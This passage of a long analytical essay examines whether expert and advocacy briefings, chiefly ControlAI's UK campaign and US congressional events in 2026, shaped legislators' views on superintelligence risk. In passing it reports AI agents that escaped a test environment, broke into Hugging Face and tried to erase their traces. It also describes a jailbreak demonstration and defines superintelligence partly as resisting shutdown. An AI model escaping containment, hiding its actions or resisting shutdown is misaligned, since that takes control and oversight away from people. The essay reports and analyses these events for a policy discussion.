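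Signatories' own explanations are better evidence of that. In February 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath went well beyond the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argued that companies race because each fears its competitors will, and that even the leading military powers risk losing control of their own systems. He had evidently followed the argument. He also cited the head of MI5, the AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report*, so ControlAI was not his only source.

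Baroness Berger, whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign, told him that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging an existential threat. Asked about success, she named both guardrails on superintelligence and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". A person can want both, but Orpheus had warned from Washington that politicians who learn how powerful AI is often conclude that their own country needs more of it. Berger's answer suggests that this can happen even to someone who accepts that superintelligence is an existential threat.

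### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign is "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" they found in recent British politics. Besides their ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, they relied on its own report, website and staff for their data about it. They compared it with eight other campaigns. Two of these did not recruit parliamentarians at all: the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from 1,152 local councillors, and Greenpeace collected them from voters. The table gives the rest, with yearly rates worked out from lgonza's totals.

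| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
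| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK (an advocacy charity) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

The two writers consider Zero Hour the closest match. Overall, ControlAI recruited about twice as fast, with 94 supporters a year against 45. Zero Hour's total includes only MPs and peers, and counting only those, ControlAI gained 70 a year. ControlAI also had more parliamentary advisers. It gained about 23 MPs and peers a year per adviser, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, so ControlAI was faster but not clearly more efficient. Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters to press its case. But its average covers more than five years, and campaigns usually sign up the most willing people first, so it would be fairer to compare the first sixteen months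 of each.

ControlAI does less well when only MPs are counted, with about 47 supporters in sixteen months, or 35 a year, compared with the People's Pledge's 87. lgonza and the co-author point out that the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and an early signature from Boris Johnson, and that 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had no contacts, and few MPs had heard of its subject.

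That is a good reply, but being new also has advantages. MPs did not have to defy a party position on superintelligence to sign ControlAI's statement, whereas 81 Conservatives defied their leadership to vote for a referendum in October 2011. The two writers nevertheless rate ControlAI's request as "high" in difficulty and the People's Pledge's as only "moderate". The opposite ranking would be at least as easy to defend, since a Labour MP who signs ControlAI's statement is asking the government to keep a promise in Labour's manifesto.

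The two writers also chose the eight campaigns, aiming for variety. They picked well-known and fairly successful ones, which should have made the comparison harder for ControlAI. But none of the eight concerned a danger from a new technology. A campaign against autonomous weapons, for example, would have faced some of the same difficulties in explaining its subject. The assessment also measures resources in staff, not money, so it gives little support to the conclusion that donations to ControlAI are among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, which would also require knowing how much a signature reduces that risk.

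None of this shows how many of the politicians would have signed without a briefing, because ControlAI had no comparison group and briefed only those who accepted. Before the campaign, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk, so very few British politicians would have taken this position unprompted, and ControlAI very probably made a difference to the 125. But ControlAI both asked politicians to sign and explained why they should, and some signed without a meeting, which suggests that asking was sometimes enough.

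### Two debates in the House of Lords

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that the organisation "sparked" them. lgonza and the co-author say once that it "spearheaded" the debates and elsewhere only that they "followed", which is the safest wording. A causal link is plausible, since dozens of peers had signed by then, but it remains ControlAI's own claim.

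In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a transcript of the day's business, a peer urges the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. ControlAI asks for almost exactly the same things. But the peer had first spoken on the subject as a hereditary member in their twenties, and traced a lifelong interest to a book called *The Silicon Idol*. A briefing may have supplied the demands or the occasion to make them, though it can't have created the concern.

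Peers also hear from others. Lord McNally, another signatory, sits on the Lords committee that covers digital matters. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), he told the House on 4 June that "our briefings seemed to come from two directions", one of which was the technology sector.

### The "kill switch" amendment

The link between briefings and action is much better documented for NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Alex Sobel tabled on 18 March 2026. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel to propose it. Sobel has written that he joined the coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians and supports ControlAI's call for binding rules. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven MPs as co-sponsors, eight of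 whom also appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. About 7% of all MPs had signed the statement, so eleven MPs chosen at random would on average have included fewer than one signatory.

About one in five of the MPs who had signed (nine of roughly 47, including Sobel) took this further step. This is the clearest sign that signatures could lead to parliamentary work, though Sobel may have asked only colleagues he knew to be sympathetic.

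NC12 would have allowed ministers to take a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result threatened catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises.

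The amendment mentions superintelligence only at the end, where it requires a twice-yearly report on possible causes of emergencies. The report would have to consider systems that can escape human oversight, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI overstates this when it says that the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The shutdown power would apply only after a system was available to many people or to essential services, so a company could train a superintelligent system without being subject to it. The amendment was therefore a modest safeguard against an emergency, far short of the ban that ControlAI wants.

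The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026) records that the MP who spoke for the clause asked whether the minister should not be able to hit "the big red button". According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the House voted on three amendments that day. It rejected one calling for a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77, and another concerned a register of hostile foreign powers. The third was probably a proposal about sharing data with countries that lack fair trials, because Sir Iain Duncan Smith had said he meant to force a vote on it, so NC12 probably never reached a vote.

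TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Clement-Jones later proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords as a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill, but ControlAI's influence on that is hard to establish because several AI companies had by then admitted that their systems had broken into other firms' computers.

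### From an amendment to a ban

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, the bill defines it by its effects. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. Regulators could hardly wait for a system to meet that test, so the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building one.

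Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Of the five signatories Stan names, all but the broadcaster Floella Benjamin are on ControlAI's list.

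This letter is relevant to the objection that ControlAI's supporters had signed only something vague. If most of the 70 were among the 93 MPs and peers who had signed the statement, up to three quarters of the 93 were also willing to ask for a ban. Alfour had hoped that supporters would take a series of increasingly difficult public actions like this. But the letter came after a summer of alarming incidents, which may have moved some people more than any briefing had. Those incidents can't explain the first 125 signatures or NC12, because ControlAI had obtained both by May.

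The government did not change its position. It declined to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was still considering narrower measures on threats to national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq expected the bill to make little progress without government support.

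One reason may be that nearly all of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, peers and members of devolved legislatures, while the government controls most legislative time. ControlAI says it presented an earlier draft bill to the prime minister's office. lgonza and the co-author found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for the industry and its allies. The more than 160 meetings gave ControlAI a group of legislators who would act on its behalf, but it had few ways to reach the people who could have accepted the amendment.

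### Canada and the United States

Lgonza and the co-author say that a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months, and that this led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Miotti makes the same claim. He says that he and a colleague testified, along with Malo Bourgon, who had warned the US Senate in 2023, and several other people who share ControlAI's concerns. But the evidence that the meetings led to the hearings is ControlAI's own account, and a committee may have found ControlAI's staff while looking for experts on a subject it had already chosen.

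Miotti lists the hearings among results up to January 2026, when ControlAI had briefed only about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined. If he is right, the hearings resulted from far fewer than 100 meetings. That would mean either that the Canadian campaign was remarkably effective or that committee members were already interested.

By August more than 30 Canadian lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call for an international "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence, a much blunter statement than the British one. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* names Liberal and Conservative MPs and several senators, and records that Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of his party, the Bloc Québécois. If ControlAI counts each Bloc MP, a large part of the Canadian total may reflect one party's decision, and dividing 30 supporters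 by 100 meetings would give a meaningless conversion rate.

The American work is at an earlier stage. lgonza and the co-author report that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. That is at most about one office in six. ControlAI gives the total as "over 100 members of Congress and staff", which counts people instead of offices, so the two figures should not be added together. The number of offices is not unusual, since Orpheus, working alone, held 50 to 70 meetings in two months in 2023. Access to members is a clearer advance, since staffers had introduced Orpheus to only two.

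These all measure attention. ControlAI has also given congressional offices in both parties a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence, which Orpheus lacked. Yet Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credits the resignation of an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, in September 2026 with alerting lawmakers to the danger. He was writing to persuade and may have exaggerated. If he is right, the briefings may have mattered most by giving lawmakers a draft before an event made them want one.

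## Congress in 2026: demonstrations, incidents and a closed Senate briefing

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026 and had mostly promoted AI innovation rather than safeguards, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By December, members of both parties were circulating bills to restrain the most advanced systems. The intervening months included expert briefings, a demonstration, a break-in by AI agents, a researcher's public resignation and an election. The order of these events is the best available clue to the briefings' effect.

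### A roundtable in April

On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who run AI projects at large companies. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that the members had different worries. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be typing sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons asked about pornographic images of real people, and John McGuire feared that a military system might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. Eric Burlison was more positive and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

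Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Omaar, an analyst at the same think tank, had been sceptical at the Senate forum in 2023. Atkinson also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

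A patient explanation would try to answer Crane's question step by step. Atkinson gave him an expert's verdict without the reasons, much as the CAIS statement had done for the opposing view. A roundtable that covers chatbots, pornography, war and factory jobs has little time for a longer answer.

The meeting does show that members of both parties were paying attention to AI months before the summer's incidents. Anthropic had just said it would limit its Mythos model to selected customers because the model appeared able to break into major institutions. This drew some of the attention, and many members brought it up. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained instead that he did not trust Congress to pass common-sense safeguards at all, a problem that better briefings on AI would not solve.

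### What the companies told committee staff

Also that spring, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their newest models in classified sessions. The Turkish news outlet Anews, citing Axios, describes these as among the first briefings the two companies had given lawmakers on the cyber threats their new models pose.

A developer is in some ways best placed to brief policymakers on its models, because it knows things about them that outsiders don't, and in a classified session it can discuss weaknesses that it would not describe in public. But it also chooses which results to present and has a product to sell. A staffer who learns that a model can find hidden flaws in a power company's software might reasonably conclude that the power company should buy access to the model and find them first. The developer has little reason to raise the question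 of whether anyone should build more capable models.

A committee aide said the sessions also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, then spoke of partnerships with industry that would let the government use AI for defence and protect American AI development from adversaries. He may have held this view before the sessions, but it is close to the reaction that Orpheus had worried about in Washington.

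Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos counts against the view that AI companies' warnings are only advertising, since the company gave up sales by doing so. But congressional staffers had no easy way to check how dangerous the model was, while British ministers could at least ask their government's own AI institute.

### A demonstration and what it leaves out

In the same week as the company sessions, members of the Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed. It showed how a person might use one to prepare violence such as a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that what he had seen after only a short time of typing in questions was "very scary".

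Demonstrations persuade quickly because viewers don't have to follow an argument or take an expert's word. Someone who thinks chatbots are only good for things like recipes can see within minutes that this is wrong. But the presenter picks the examples, and a viewer can't tell from a few alarming answers whether the instructions would have worked, how much they add to what a determined person could find elsewhere, or how hard it was to bypass the safeguards beforehand.

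This demonstration also had little to do with loss of control. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user rather than from the system's own goals. Pfluger concluded that models need guardrails to keep children safe, which fitted what he had seen. Congress could act on that conclusion by requiring stronger filters, without ever discussing whether companies should train superintelligence. No superintelligent system exists to demonstrate, so the risk from superintelligence still has to be explained.

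Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, tried to explain AI risk in public on 29 April with a 75-minute panel livestreamed from the Capitol. The panelists were the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four thought prominent warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated.

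Tegmark invited listeners to visit the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. The example is memorable and illustrates one step of Bourgon's 2023 argument, that greater intelligence brings power over others. It doesn't explain why a machine would use that power against us, which is the step sceptics dispute. Zeng instead thought existing systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much these systems understand.

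Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so his presence was some evidence that Chinese experts take the danger seriously, though it didn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

### Coxon's resignation

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. They then tried to erase their traces, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

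The larger burst of activity in Congress came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned and left the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and on leaving on 8 September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Straits Times reports in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and gave up his equity in Anthropic to say so. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

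Within three days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Hawley, who had said in 2023 that he needed to get educated, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and sent Altman 16 questions. Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing on AI rules, also wrote to Altman.

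Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was also preparing a Senate bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation largely motivated it, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). These sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to look urgent, but they had no obvious reason to credit Coxon over the break-in or the experts who had briefed Congress.

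Coxon's post moved Congress more visibly than the break-in did. One explanation is that the break-in needed interpreting, and a legislator could treat it as a cybersecurity problem, whereas Coxon stated a conclusion that anyone could understand. He was also an insider who had made a sacrifice to speak. The timing helped too, because Congress was about to return from recess with an election eight weeks away. His post might have had less effect if members had not already known about the break-in.

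Coxon's warning did not persuade everyone who noticed it. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This member still backed a proposed select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to learn extensively about AI when a select committee could do it. This division of work is reasonable, but it would leave the member relying on colleagues' conclusions, as with the cue-taking that may explain some of ControlAI's signatures.

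Others attacked Coxon himself. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and have links to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. If he had coordinated with them, that would be a reason to ask who else was involved, but not evidence about whether AI developers can control what they build.

### Was it the first time politicians had heard from a researcher?

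Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology policy and communications, offered an explanation for the reaction to Coxon's warning, a week before Hinton came to the Capitol to brief members. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," he says in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

Researchers had spoken to Congress before, so Silverman was wrong if he meant that they had not. Russell and Bourgon had addressed the Senate forum in December 2023, and Tegmark and Krueger had spoken at the Capitol in April. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) notes that Congress had already held many roundtables, briefings and hearings on AI.

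He said "most politicians", however, which is harder to dismiss. Only six senators had attended any part of the 2023 forum on catastrophic risks. ControlAI had briefed 18 of the 535 members of Congress in about nine months. Many more offices had sent a staffer to a briefing or event, but a staffer's summary is not the same as hearing the speaker. Most members may well never have heard a researcher explain why he was afraid.

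Members of Congress read Coxon's post, or read about it, but could not ask him why he believed what he wrote. His warning gave them a strong reason to seek an explanation, and some did.

On 9 September OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "policy window is open, for now". Three days later Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Legislators had now heard a warning from a critic of the companies and a call to slow down from the companies' own leaders, which made it harder to dismiss AI risk as the concern of a few activists.

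### Resistance from Trump and Johnson

President Donald Trump called warnings about AI part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main reason was competition with China, which he presents as a race with one winner. But he had earlier said he favoured kill switches, so his position was less fixed than these remarks suggest.

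Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China, and that Congress should handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies, without panic. He preferred to meet with the heads of the AI companies. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) quotes him describing the aim as a "partnership".

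Laws written in a few days before an election are often bad, so Johnson had a point about haste. His argument about China addresses the fear that a hostile government will get the best AI first, but Hinton and Coxon were warning that developers can't control what they are building. Orpheus had pointed out that winning the race does not remove that danger.

Sanders thought Trump had very little understanding of the issue and was mainly concerned with the economic cost of a slowdown, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders'dan kontrolsüz süper yapay zekaya karşı uyarı*, which relays an interview with the Associated Press. A good briefing might help if Trump doesn't understand the risk, but probably wouldn't if he simply cares more about the economy. He did have access to people who could explain the risk, as he had lunch with Amodei and other company heads on 29 September.

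Both parties were divided. Among Republicans, Luna wanted the special session that Johnson opposed, while Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had co-written a kill-switch bill, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, but many Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. The House had four working days left before the recess, and some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay it until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

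Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on 14 September. He wanted it to cover tests of the most advanced models, China's access to chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Senators of both parties might have found such a briefing easier to attend than an event hosted by Sanders. But all three subjects concern national security, and a briefing could cover them thoroughly while barely mentioning loss of control.

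### The briefing of 16 September

Sanders had sent his own invitation to all senators on 9 September, citing Coxon's post and saying Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The briefing's timing, and probably part of its audience, was therefore due to the resignation. It was scheduled for 4 to 5 p.m., and the speakers were to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

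The Next Web noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Three people sharing an hour have about 20 minutes each, compared with about seven for each expert at the 2023 forum. That is enough time to explain an argument and take some questions. But senators heard no informed sceptic such as Ng, so anyone who doubted the argument had to work out the objections alone. Cotra was an especially useful choice because she could describe an event she had investigated rather than make a forecast.

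Members of both houses attended the briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which cites NBC News. Because it was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody gave sworn testimony or kept a record. The public knows only what people told reporters, who mostly quoted Hinton.

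Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and that many now expected it in a few years. He said AI had begun to design better AI, which he called recursive self-improvement, and that it would get out of control unless people slowed down. He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl".

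A senator can check only part of Hinton's reasoning. She can ask the companies how much of their research AI now does, but she can't verify that the process will run out of control or that the deadline is one year rather than five. Forecasts have shortened, but that doesn't make the latest ones right. Naming a deadline also puts the speaker's credibility at risk, because people will remember it in September 2027.

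Afterwards, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had only minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents. Ted Lieu said that people should control AI and not the reverse, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, and Sanders spoke of growing urgency among members. It is hard to tell from these remarks what the briefing changed, because Lieu had already signed the CAIS statement in 2023 and Sanders had organised the event.

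Kennedy is the more interesting case because his party's leaders were resisting the argument and he was not an obvious ally of Sanders. He described the danger as AI ceasing to be a tool and becoming an independent species through recursive self-improvement, which is a fair summary of the worry. He may not have learned this at the briefing, since Coxon had also warned about self-improving systems the week before.

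### Two bills that one senator could stop

On the day of the briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that approves a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. The bill would have required companies selling advanced models to build in a way to shut them down, but the companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it. HuffPost Greece reports that Kennedy made the request a few hours after the briefing, though it mistakenly attributes the bill to Hinton.

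Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

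Paul's question about prescriptions was a fair criticism of a broad bill, and narrower drafting could have addressed it. His other point shows that legislators can learn about AI instead of acting, as well as to prepare to act. A legislator who says Congress needs to understand more may mean it, or may want to put off a decision, and the people offering briefings can't always tell which.

On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure with a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

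This time Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said he shared the safety concerns but thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a federal law that also dealt with the many different state laws, and said he was still working on his own bill with Klobuchar and Thune.

Cruz did not dispute that AI could be dangerous, and had called it "scary stuff" on television three weeks earlier. His objections were about who should regulate it and whether states should keep their power to do so. A briefing like Hinton's doesn't help with those questions, which the staffers who had asked Orpheus for draft legislation in 2023 seem to have expected.

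The two objections also don't show how many senators opposed either bill, because one was enough each time. But the Republican leadership could have scheduled an ordinary vote. Instead, on the day Cruz objected, Trump and the company heads signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside reviews. Its only reference to legislation was a statement that turning these steps into law might make sense "over time." Asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

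The main proposals differed in what they would restrict, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out for most of them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | When | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | June | Require audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
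| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | In committee since July | Require developers to be able to shut systems down; let the government order it after certain catastrophes |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | 16 September, blocked | Require a shutdown mechanism that the company controls |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | September | Bar superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
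| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (Democrat) | 29 September, blocked | Set enforceable standards; give a board early access to new models |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill comes close to addressing what the speakers on 16 September warned about, since it would restrict what companies may develop. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already done the first, so the bill's scope depends heavily on how many of the criteria a system would have to meet.

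### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

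In the election, Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat, and Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, won a Senate seat. Congress will therefore have more members sympathetic to concerns about AI risk in 2027 than in 2026, even if no briefing persuaded anyone.

Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member votes and every Democrat agrees. An ordinary bill that is filibustered in the Senate needs 60 votes, or four Republicans. Sanders's briefing had reached one Republican. Sanders was still hopeful about Trump, and told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that the president "changes his mind every day".

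In November, House members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. It may also allow for more patient explanation than a single hour with Hinton, because members who meet regularly can return to questions they didn't understand. The select committee's prospects were less certain, because several incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

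By 4 December Congress still hadn't agreed on which ideas should become law, or on whether a federal law should override state ones. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should be a national emergency. Nat Purser, who works on policy for a group that supports compulsory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. She told AP this was because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws, and did not mention briefings.

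### What the briefings could have caused

Much of the September activity came before the Sanders briefing, so the briefing can't have caused it. Dozens of members had called for action by 11 September. Schumer had already demanded his classified session, and Sanders had announced his bill. Kennedy's bill was very probably written before he heard Hinton, since he brought it to the floor the same day. The briefing could at most have persuaded him to press ahead that afternoon.

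In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark says that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, after the briefing and a conference where Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, had both spoken. Tegmark was one of the three briefers, so he is not a neutral judge of their success. He seems to be right about the mood, but it had changed before he arrived.

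The earlier explanations more likely had some influence, though a less direct one. The FRONTIER Act dates from June and the AI Kill Switch Act was in committee by July, so some members had proposals ready when Coxon resigned. Those members may have learned what to ask for from people like Orpheus, ControlAI's meetings or the April sessions, but they may equally have learned it from their own staff or the news. British advocates had likewise found an audience only after ChatGPT's release.

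If Schumer had got his briefing for all 100 senators, the organisers could have tested its effect by splitting them at random into two groups and briefing one a week before the other. Anyone could then have compared what the two groups said and sponsored during that week, while both were reading the same news. Fifty senators per group would be too few to reveal a small effect, but a similar test could draw on the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States.

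## An email experiment on AI policy with 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and measured who responded (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They wanted to know whether a story attracts a legislator's attention as well as expert information does. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they invited the offices to a real webinar that December. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

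Orpheus and García Martínez both had to get strangers to answer an email before they could explain anything. The trial is about that step.

### Six versions of the email

Schiff and Schiff drew lots to decide which of six versions each office received. Each version combined one of three kinds of content with one of two frames, meaning the aspect of AI that the email emphasised:

| Content | Economic frame | Ethical frame |
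|---|---|---|
| Story | For example, growing competition between the US and China | For example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Neutral facts and a fact sheet on economic and geopolitical effects | Neutral facts and a fact sheet on social and ethical effects |
| Background (the comparison group) | Basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website | The same |

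An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%. (In a London School of Economics blog article, Schiff and Schiff give about 30% for stories.) The economic and ethical frames did equally well within each party.

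The success of the stories surprised the researchers, because governments that want to understand AI mostly try to acquire expertise, for instance through task forces and technical fellowships. But some of the advantage over the background email may come from the links, since a story or fact sheet about AI is more interesting to click on than an organisation's website. That would still be useful for advocates to know, because they could write about the subject before writing about themselves.

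It may also matter whose story the sender tells. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a series of trials that emailed legislators about substance use. Recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders wrote about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject than when the email had no story. Telling someone else's story didn't help and sometimes made things worse. The story about Williams was also someone else's, and it did about as well as expert information. An advocate who explains why she herself became worried might do better, though the Penn State trials were about substance use, not AI.

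### From percentages to offices

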